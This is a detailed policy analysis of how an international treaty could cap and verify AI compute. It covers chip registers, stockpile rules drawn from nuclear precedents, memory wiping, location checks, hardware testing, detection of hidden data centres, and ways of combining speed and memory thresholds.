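| 10,000 installed chips | 25,000 H100-equivalents in use and 10,000 in storage |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents installed | 10,000 in use and any amount in storage |
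| 10,000 H100-equivalents held | 10,000 in total |
| 2,500 H100-equivalents of new chips a year | 10,000 if chips last four years, but heading for 15,000 if they last six |

A limit on installed chips is the easiest to inspect, but it allows a stockpile of uninstalled ones. A limit on all chips held would prevent this, but inspectors would have to look in warehouses, repair shops and lorries as well as data centres.

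A production limit works slowly and does not restrict existing chips. In the long run, the stock of chips equals annual production multiplied by the number of years that owners keep them, so owners can enlarge the stock by keeping chips longer.

The draft tracks chips from manufacture to destruction instead of capping the total. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared cluster. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chip. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, and nobody could salvage their parts without permission. This last rule is sensible because owners could otherwise hide chips most easily by reporting them as broken.

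The draft's optional limit on the "total annual production of AI chips" has a gap because it doesn't specify a unit. A million Rubins have as much TPP as 8.8 million H100s. The draft partly makes up for this by restricting research into faster chips and better ways of making them, so replacements could never be much faster than the best chip available when the treaty began. But most installed chips are older than that one, so owners could still gain a great deal of computing power by upgrading to it.

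The commentary on the draft at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also considers banning all new AI chips, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove impossible. The world's stock would shrink as chips wore out, and there would be no new ones to divert. But the world would lose everything useful that new chips might have done, and inspectors would still have to check that factories had stopped making them.

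### Spare missiles and spare chips

Stockpiles matter most if a party decides to break the agreement. In 2024 xAI said it had set up 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days, or about 820 a day. At that pace, a party with 10,000 spare chips could install them in 12 days if the building already had power and cooling. The draft requires parties to update their chip registers only every 90 days.

Nuclear treaties offer a precedent because a silo could in principle be reloaded with a second missile. Baker writes that American and Soviet treaties generally limited "deployed" weapons, meaning those ready for launch, so a missile in a warehouse usually didn't count. Negotiators therefore needed other rules to prevent spare missiles from being made ready quickly.

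SALT II contained three such rules. Neither side could:

- supply launch areas with more intercontinental missiles than they needed for normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement;
- store missiles at launch sites beyond normal deployment, which the treaty defined as one missile per launcher;
- develop, test or deploy systems for reloading launchers rapidly.

The treaty treated launchers and bombers more strictly than missiles. A launcher or bomber still counted when it was in storage, under repair or mothballed, until its owner had dismantled it by an agreed procedure. The draft's rule for broken chips is very similar.

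SALT II never took effect. In January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. START, which did take effect, repeated the ban on rapid reloading and added numerical limits. It allowed each side 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers. It set no total for spare silo missiles, but a silo base could have only two of each type with six sets of equipment for lowering them into silos, or four missiles with two sets. A base could therefore have more spares or more equipment to load them, but not both. Storage sites had to be at least 100 kilometres from silo bases for the same type of missile.

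These rules suggest how a treaty might treat spare chips, though this is an inference from the texts. A site needs some spares for repairs, and failure records can show how many. During a 54-day period of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their memory. If each had required a new chip, the replacement rate would be about 9% a year, or 75 chips a month for a site with 10,000. The true rate is probably lower, because restarting a chip sometimes fixes it. A site of that size could explain a few hundred spares as maintenance, but not 5,000.

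A treaty could also adapt START's trade-off between spare missiles and loading equipment. Spare chips are of little use without racks, power and cooling, so the treaty could allow more spares at sites with no empty capacity to run them. The 100-kilometre rule would achieve much less for chips, because an eight-GPU server fits in a van and could cover the distance in two hours, whereas intercontinental missiles are large and need special vehicles.

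### Putting a different model into the same chips

A chip that runs a permitted model can run a forbidden one as soon as the new parameters are in its memory. The loading time depends on the route the parameters take. The table assumes 1 TB of data, which is a trillion parameters at 8 bits each.

| Route | Speed | Time to load 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's limit for a pod | 125 KB/s | 93 days |
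| The limit in the 2026 prototype | 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| The draft's threshold for linking servers | 25 gigabits per second | 320 seconds |
| Eight fast disks inside the server | About 50 GB/s | 20 seconds |

A strict bandwidth limit makes reloading over the network very slow, which is why the prototype exceeded its own limit when it loaded a permitted model. But the limit doesn't restrict loading from disks. A typical eight-GPU server has about 30 TB of disk space, enough for thirty such models, and an employee could carry in another disk.

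Whether reloading matters depends on what the treaty forbids, and the draft mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using models whose parameters are already public, so switching between two such models would be legal. But they warn that if someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, the treaty would have to control inference too and use more invasive checks.

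Reloading could also help a cheat carry out secret reinforcement learning. The cheat could generate attempts at problems on declared inference chips and update the model at a small hidden site. The declared chips would need to load each new version, perhaps every few minutes or hours, so slow or interrupted loading would hinder the scheme.

### Wiping memory

Some researchers have proposed erasing the chips' memory at regular intervals, so that a forbidden model never has time to arrive. The inspector can't simply trust the operator's software to do this, and one version of the proposal works as follows:

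1. The inspector sends a short random number, and the chips use it to generate enough data to fill their memory.
2. The inspector asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data at short notice. Producing the data takes a while, so a chip can answer in time only if it has really stored it.
3. The operator reloads the permitted model from a source that the inspector has checked, at full speed.

Computer scientists suggested similar "proofs of secure erasure" for small embedded devices in 2010. Proving erasure on a data-centre rack is much harder. A rack with 72 B200s has 13.8 TB of fast memory, and a hidden 1 GB model would occupy only 0.007% of it, so the test would have to account for practically every byte, including memory that the chips' firmware reserves.

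Wiping works best with a bandwidth limit, which caps the data that can arrive between two wipes at the permitted speed multiplied by the interval. The last two columns show the share of working time a legitimate operator would lose to reloading a 1 TB model.

| Interval between wipes | Most that could arrive at 1 MB/s | Time lost, reloading from local disks | Time lost, reloading at 25 gigabits per second |
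|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3 GB | 7% | Reloading takes longer than the interval |
| 1 hour | 3.6 GB | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1 day | 86 GB | 0.02% | 0.4% |

A daily wipe would add almost no overhead but would leave enough time to load a model with 86 billion parameters at 8 bits. An hourly wipe would leave too little time to load a large model in full.

Periodic wipes and a bandwidth limit might not keep out a modified version of the permitted model. Developers can often change a model's behaviour with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. If an adapter were 0.1% of the size of a 1 TB model, it would take up 1 GB and arrive in 17 minutes under the bandwidth limit. The inspector's procedure would supply the rest of the model after each wipe. Preventing this would require wipes every few minutes or a much lower bandwidth limit.

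The disks and the server's main memory also have to be dealt with, since a forbidden model could be stored there while the chips are wiped. Overwriting a 3.84 TB disk at 4 GB per second takes 16 minutes, so doing it every hour would be seriously disruptive. Removing local disks would be simpler, but every reload would then have to come over the network, with the higher overhead shown in the table.

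Users would notice frequent wipes mainly in long tasks. A wipe destroys the stored context of every conversation, so the chip has to process each conversation again before continuing it. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a conversation of 128,000 tokens, that takes an H100 at least 18 seconds at half its peak 8-bit speed. An agent working for an hour with a context that long would lose about 18 seconds to a single wipe, but more than three and a half minutes if wipes came every five minutes, not counting the time to reload the model. Operators could reduce the loss by saving the contexts elsewhere and restoring them, but inspectors would then have to make sure that the saved files contained only conversations.

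## How could inspectors check these properties?

Inspectors could begin with methods that need no new technology. MIRI expects that they could visit data centres, count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately once governments let them in. Methods built into the chips would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Physical inspection is deployable now, but many of the methods that a treaty would need most, such as secure meters inside the chips, still need research and development.

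### Counting chips

To check how many chips an operator has, an inspector needs a register to compare the count with. Operators would list the chips they own and where they keep them, and update the register whenever they sold or moved one. Scher and Thiergart think a regulator could set this up in less than a year. Koopmanschap and Barten found a register of chip locations in seven of the eight sets of proposals they compared.

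At the site, the inspector counts the chips, picks some entries from the register at random and checks that each of those chips is in its place with the right serial number. The number to check depends on how small a discrepancy the inspector needs to detect. These are the numbers for a site that declares 10,000 chips.

| Declared chips that are missing or wrongly described | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
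|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 16 | 1,707 |

The last row is the relevant one for MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A strict limit on small clusters therefore means that large sites also take more work to inspect.

New chips are easier to register than the millions already sold, which nobody has tracked centrally. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient at present, because governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. But only three of the eight sets of proposals include inspections of chip factories. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and intelligence.

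Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and distributed training lets several small sites do the work of a large one.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors could also check location without a visit. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

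Timing a chip's replies can usually identify the region or country it is in, but not the building. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart believe that existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough against the most capable states, and that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop.

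Companies already use simpler versions. Alphabet reportedly checks the location of its own AI chips this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

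Fleet Intelligence is a small program that runs on the customer's own servers, as World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains. It contains no satellite positioning device and can't switch a chip off remotely. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the hardware is still there, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

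The US Congress may soon make some kind of location check compulsory. News reports differ on how much the Chip Security Act would demand:

- It would require chip makers to track the location of advanced processors and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.
- The version that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March would not force companies to add tracking technology or remote off-switches, and it would accept some existing security practices, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).
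- The Commerce Department would have to put location checks in place and study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package with few changes. Congress had not yet passed the package. If the bill still leaves the choice of methods open, the Commerce Department will decide how strict the checks are when it later writes the rules.

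### Testing speed and memory

The closest existing precedent for checking what a chip can do is the laboratory test in the January 2026 export rule. The laboratory chooses its own sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips' TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and amount of memory in the package are no higher than the exporter stated. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to test the chips in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip model's specifications since its launch.

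A laboratory can measure a chip's speed by timing large matrix multiplications, and its memory bandwidth by timing how long it takes to read a known amount of data. To check memory capacity, the laboratory can fill the memory and read everything back, or open a package and count the memory stacks.

A speed test shows only that a chip is at least as fast as the result, but a cap requires proof that it is no faster. If firmware limits the chip's speed, a test run with that firmware will measure only the limited speed. The laboratory therefore also needs design information from the manufacturer, such as how many Tensor Cores work, how fast the clock can run and whether burnt fuses or firmware impose the limit.

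The American arrangement would need changes before a treaty could use it. China is unlikely to accept results from laboratories that only the United States approves, so the parties would need joint laboratories or a right to test each other's samples. Testing would also have to begin at the factory, because chips that a country makes for itself never cross a border. The export rule requires no further tests after chips arrive. There may be fewer shipments to learn from, since, according to Eastland, NVIDIA said in late 2026 that it had stopped selling the H200s it was licensed to send to China.

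### Matching installed chips to the tested sample

Laboratory results are useful to an inspector only if the data centre's chips are the same as those tested. NVIDIA already fuses a unique key into each H100 during manufacture, which could help inspectors check this. The chip can use the key to sign a random number supplied by the inspector. If the register lists that key under a tested batch, the inspector knows which batch the chip came from.

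Inspectors could also identify a chip by measuring tiny manufacturing differences that are hard to copy. Engineers call a circuit designed for this a physical unclonable function. Ansari says that its use in a chip registry needs more research on security and feasibility.

A key or fingerprint identifies the processor but doesn't rule out changes to the circuit board or memory around it, such as those in the rebuilt gaming cards. Inspectors could check for such changes by removing a few installed chips at random, testing them in a laboratory and cutting some open. But destroying 294 H100s, the sample needed to detect that 100 chips in 10,000 are wrong, would cost $7 million to $9 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each. In a practical scheme, inspectors would probably read the keys of many chips, run speed tests on fewer and destroy only a handful.

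Ansari describes a four-level scale for audits of AI companies. Destructive tests and short-notice inspections belong to the highest level, which the researchers who proposed the scale didn't think was technically or organisationally feasible yet.

### Checking the links

An inspector can look at ports, cables or traffic. Ports show how much data a server could exchange. A typical server with eight H100s has eight 400-gigabit-per-second ports for links to other servers, or 3,200 gigabits per second in total. Even one of these ports is faster than the draft treaty's 25-gigabit threshold, so counting ports would make almost every AI server look like part of a larger cluster.

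Inspectors could see from the cables which ports are in use on the day of the visit. They couldn't trace every cable, since a single NVIDIA rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs has more than 5,000 copper cables linking its GPUs. But that wiring is the same in every rack of the same model, so inspectors could identify the model and focus on the cables that leave the rack. They could compare those cables with a declared wiring plan and seal unused ports.

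Only a traffic monitor shows what the links carry between visits. The monitor in the 2026 bandwidth prototype ran on the inspected party's own machines, which made it easy to falsify. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a separate device on the lines that connect a data centre to the outside world. It works in four steps:

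1. The device makes a copy of the data that enters or leaves.
2. It turns the copy into hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal what the data was.
3. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. The inspectors can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to them.

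Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive glass splitters give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also rewrites parts of each message and adjusts its timing, which leaves less room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

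The design depends on other checks, including monitoring the building to ensure that no data leaves by another route. The device would make it hard to send out the results of a secret training run but wouldn't directly prevent the run itself, and it wouldn't cover undeclared chips. The operator must also store all the recorded data for as long as the agreement requires.

### Catching alterations between visits

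Seals on racks and ports show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. Cameras show people moving chips or cables, but not changes in software. Signed firmware guards against some of those changes. When an H100 starts, it checks that its built-in software carries NVIDIA's digital signature, so an owner can't simply install their own version. Inspectors could compare the installed version with an approved list.

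The signature restricts the owner but not the manufacturer, which can sign any version. This would matter to a country inspecting chips that its rival made itself. NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for cloud companies whose customers share hardware. Ansari quotes a RAND report's warning that these protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

The interval between visits also matters. If an owner removed 1,000 H100s from a declared site the day after an inspection, those chips could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, on its assumptions of 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers. An inspector who returned after a month would find the chips missing, but a model trained on them might already exist. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes detection at that stage as information rather than a warning. Where visits alone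 would be too infrequent, Scher and Thiergart recommend continuous camera surveillance and controls on who and what leaves the site.

### Counters and security processors on the chip

The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. In principle, an inspector could use them to find out how much work a chip had done since the last visit, which can't be determined by inspecting the hardware.

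Engineers put performance counters in chips for debugging. Owners normally have no reason to falsify measurements of their own programs, so the designers didn't protect the counters against tampering by owners. Software reads the counters through the firmware, with no independent safeguard. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering and the weakest against a determined cheat. He would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and develop new hardware for treaties.

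One design for new hardware puts thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each circuit allows a set amount of computation, then stops part of the chip until the circuit receives a new signed licence. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. If some circuits fail, others can serve as backups, but they are all exposed because they are spread across the chip with no single barrier around them. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit leave enough room for proper protection.

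Another design places one security processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor monitors the instructions and data passing in and out of the chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole check then depends on it. Nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years before enough chips have them. Even if work had begun in 2026, the mechanisms would not be widespread until about 2032 to 2034. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could add the enclosure to existing chips sooner, with one to two years of development and a year of production and installation. Technicians would need access to every chip, so inspectors would first have to find all the chips.

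Ansari argues that these devices can be breakable, as long as tampering costs ordinary companies more than complying does and tampering by a state leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A weakness hidden in the design or introduced at the factory is a greater danger, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

In the table below, the ratings for registers, location checks, keys and counters are Ansari's.

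| Property | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Register and random checks | Inspections now, registers near-term | Covers only declared chips |
| Location | Timed replies to servers | Near-term | Relies on a secret key |
| Speed and memory | Laboratory tests of samples | Required by a US export rule | May miss capacity that firmware has switched off |
| Identity of installed chips | Keys fused into the chip | Near-term for ordinary use, more research needed against states | Doesn't cover the board or added memory |
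| Links | Port and cable inspections | Possible now | Shows only the day of the visit |
| Traffic | Independent network device | Design only | Needs guards against other routes out |
| Alterations | Seals, cameras, signed firmware, repeat visits | Possible now | The manufacturer can sign new firmware |
| Operations performed | Secure on-chip counters | Research and development | Years from wide use |

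### Finding undeclared chips

All of these methods start with hardware that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten assess what inspectors might miss, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. It identified the buildings for 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large sites. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers about 0.5% of the total.

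Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, but the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings of that size. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Smaller AI sites are harder to find because their cooling equipment is more ordinary, but they could still break a strict limit on training.

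| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning outside a 12-metre container | 117 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts. Their judgement rests on one public analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

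Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centres. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, smelters and other factories that run day and night. At 0.1 megawatts, a data centre's electricity use resembles that of millions of medium-sized businesses.

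A lower cap is therefore much harder to enforce. If a treaty banned only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, as two of the plans compared earlier would, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to exceed the limit. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a single container of 100 H100s could exceed it in four months. To enforce the strictest proposals, inspectors would need to find sites about a hundredth the size that satellites can reliably detect.

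All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a secret facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think further investigation could trace most of the chips with unknown owners, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the stock of hidden chips can't grow, so inspectors need to search only for chips made before the agreement.

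Whistleblowers can sometimes reveal violations that satellites can't detect. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay them 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill, which still needed House approval, would also require the government to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rewards are likely to work better against big operations, because a small site employs fewer people who might report it.

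### What inspections give away

Daley argues that inspections of AI hardware will face the same conflict between verification and secrecy that arose in negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

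Each property added to a cap gives inspectors another reason to look inside a country's facilities. Counting chips reveals how many the country has and where they are, and an enemy could use the locations in a war. Tests of speed and memory show how good its domestically made chips are and whether it can get enough high-bandwidth memory. Wiring plans show how many chips it can use for one job and how its laboratories organise training. Daley adds that inspectors could learn which sites do national-security work, and that even summary records of chip use could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments.

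Several proposals would reduce this exposure. Timed replies can show which country a chip is in without giving its address. The network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues gives inspectors hashes instead of data. For a register, the owner could hand over a hash of each entry, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents, and inspectors would choose which entries to open.

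At a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors who opened 294 entries in the register would see less than 3% of it. They would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry if there were 100, but only a 38% chance if there were 16. To raise that 38% to 95%, they would have to open 17% of the register. A lower threshold therefore requires a party to disclose more about its declared hardware, and it also makes undeclared hardware harder to find.

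Daley calls for "filterability", which means that inspectors could separate evidence of compliance from other information, and that the inspected party could check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced the amount of unrelated information revealed in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could do this against a hostile state. Better analysis may not help, because the software that detects a banned training run can also extract secrets from harmless records, including records that a rival has stored for years.

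He expects the problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. How much doubt to accept is a political decision, though tests can establish how much there is.

Daley therefore wants the two sides to test possible systems together before they negotiate, to find out what each one detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. An international group of scientists did similar work on nuclear test monitoring, and its ideas later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The work took two decades, much longer than the current gap between generations of AI chips.

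## How can several measures be combined into one limit?

Fourteen H20s have more memory than sixteen H100s but only about an eighth of their processing speed. Whether a cap treats them as the larger or the smaller set depends on how it combines the two measures. There are four main designs:

- One index: the rule adds up a single quantity, such as TPP, and ignores the rest.
- Separate limits: exceeding any one of them triggers the rule.
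- Joint limits: only hardware that exceeds all of them triggers the rule.
- A weighted score: the rule converts each property into points and caps the total.

The November 2026 US limit on rented chips is an index, set at 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). MIRI's draft treaty sets separate limits on speed and memory for its covered chip clusters. A 25% US tariff on certain imported chips uses joint limits. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, one clause covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 only if their memory bandwidth also falls within a stated range.

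Separate and joint limits are easy to confuse because "and" and "or" change places when a rule grants permission instead of imposing a restriction. For example, the January 2026 export rule offers lenient review only to chips below both its thresholds, but a summary by the Council on Foreign Relations has "or" where the regulation has "and". With "or", the rule would be much looser, since a chip of any speed could qualify if its memory were slow enough.

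### Four chips under four designs

The table applies each design to the draft treaty's ceilings of 253,184 TPP (16 H100-equivalents) and 1,280 GB. It shows the largest number of identical chips that an owner could keep in one place without monitoring. The last column uses a score in which speed and memory have equal weight:

score = 0.5 × (TPP ÷ 15,824) + 0.5 × (memory in GB ÷ 80)

An H100 scores exactly 1, and the ceiling is 16.

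| Chip | TPP | Memory | Speed alone | Memory alone | Either limit triggers | Only both trigger | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 | 13 | 106 | 23 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 256 GB | 12 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

For the H20, dividing 253,184 by 2,368 gives 106.9, and dividing 1,280 by 96 gives 13.3. Both round down, because one more chip would exceed the limit. Five MI325Xs have exactly 1,280 GB, which is still permitted. (AMD first announced this chip with 288 GB, which would have reduced the number to four, so a treaty should use the specifications of chips as shipped.)

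The choice of design makes no difference for the H100, because the draft's ceilings are multiples of that chip's specifications, but it makes an eightfold difference for the H20.

### What engineers would build

Under a TPP index, an engineer would design a chip like the H20, with slow arithmetic and as much memory as possible. The 106 H20s that the index allows have 10,176 GB of memory, in principle enough to train a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, though slowly. An index can also understate the effect of chips already on sale. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, selling China as many H200s as the January rule allows would raise the country's total processing power by more than 250% over the level projected for 2026. Its inference capacity would increase even more, because of the H200's memory.

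Separate limits leave less room for lopsided designs. An owner can have only 13 H20s, which together have less processing speed than two H100s. An owner's best strategy is to reach every limit at once and then improve whatever the rule leaves out. Navies did this after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Several countries built large numbers of cruisers at or near both limits and competed on speed and armour. Under the draft, the equivalent would be a chip with 80 GB for each H100-equivalent of speed and the fastest possible memory and links.

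With joint limits, an engineer needs to keep only one property within its limit and would choose the one that matters least to the buyer. Four of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would escape monitoring because they have only 1,152 GB of memory, even though they have the speed of 35 H100s. Any number of chips with huge memories would also escape, as long as their combined TPP was no more than 253,184.

Joint limits suit the tariff better because it is meant to single out particular products. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that the H200 and MI325X are the only chips covered by both the tariff and the January export rule. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but the tariff does not cover it because its memory is slower.

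A weighted score lets owners have more of one property if they have less of another. The 23 H20s it allows have 2,208 GB of memory, enough to train a model with about 158 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion under the draft's memory limit. The weights would also be hard to negotiate. An owner could have 44 H20s if speed counted for 80% of the score, but only 16 if it counted for 20%. A country with many H20s would want speed to count for more, while a country buying Rubins would want it to count for less. Neither could prove that its weights were right, because the relative value of speed and memory depends on the work the chips do.

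In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee on competition with China's Communist Party, proposed rating chips by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. It did not specify how much each measure should count.

### Harmless machines

The designs also differ in which ordinary users they burden. The machines in this table are plausible examples, not actual sites.

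| Machine | H100-equivalents | Memory | TPP index | Either limit | Both limits | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster of 17 A100s | 5.4 | 1,360 GB | Exempt | Monitored | Exempt | Exempt |
| Hospital server with eight MI325Xs | 10.6 | 2,048 GB | Exempt | Monitored | Exempt | Monitored |
| Film studio with 50 RTX 4090s | 16.7 | 1,200 GB | Monitored | Monitored | Exempt | Exempt |
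| Online shop recommending products with 24 H100s | 24 | 1,920 GB | Monitored | Monitored | Monitored | Monitored |

Separate limits catch all four machines, while joint limits catch only the shop's. But the gap in joint limits that spares harmless owners would also let a cheat keep 106 H20s. If exceeding a limit leads to an inspection rather than a ban, catching too many machines is probably a smaller mistake than catching too few.

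No combination of hardware measures can exempt an online retailer based on how it uses its chips. A regulator would have to look at the use itself, as the November 2026 rule does by exempting recommender systems. That exemption covers online retailers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Someone then has to check how the chips are used.

### How fast a fixed limit loses force

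Better training methods would weaken a limit of any design. Scher and colleagues take their assumed threefold yearly improvement from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The study estimated that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft's ban begins. The table shows how long they would need to train an equally capable model after further progress. The last column shows when the limit would have to fall to a single H100 to keep the time at two years.

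| Yearly reduction in operations needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Limit falls to one H100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 13 months | 4 months | 37 days | 56 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 27 days | 3 days | 30 months |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 4.6 months | 5 days | 4 hours | 20 months |

The four-hour figure is unreliable because a trend measured over the past decade may not continue that far. But even at the slowest rate, a two-year obstacle would shrink to four months within three years.

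The smallest clusters may benefit less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many past improvements in small-scale experiments and could reproduce only a small part of the estimated gain. They concluded that much of the gain appears only in large models and that small models have progressed far more slowly than people assumed.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If the draft's restrictions on research failed and the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

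### Fixed numbers and scheduled reductions

A fixed threshold is the most predictable kind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and that number never needed to follow technical progress because they wanted to limit the size of the explosion itself. Processing speed, by contrast, is only a proxy for what a developer can build with it, so a fixed cap on speed allows more capable systems as methods improve.

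The parties could instead agree on a series of reductions in advance. If they expected a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two. Owners would know the future limits, but the schedule could easily be wrong. At the slowest rate in the table, a limit of 4.9 would be low enough after two years, so the parties would be monitoring small workstations unnecessarily. At the fastest rate, the limit would need to be about 0.6 after two years.

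A schedule can also cover more sites as inspectors' capacity grows. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and, in the next 30 days, those with more than 10,000. Inspectors could then begin with the sites that are easiest to find, but owners of smaller sites would have time to hide their chips.

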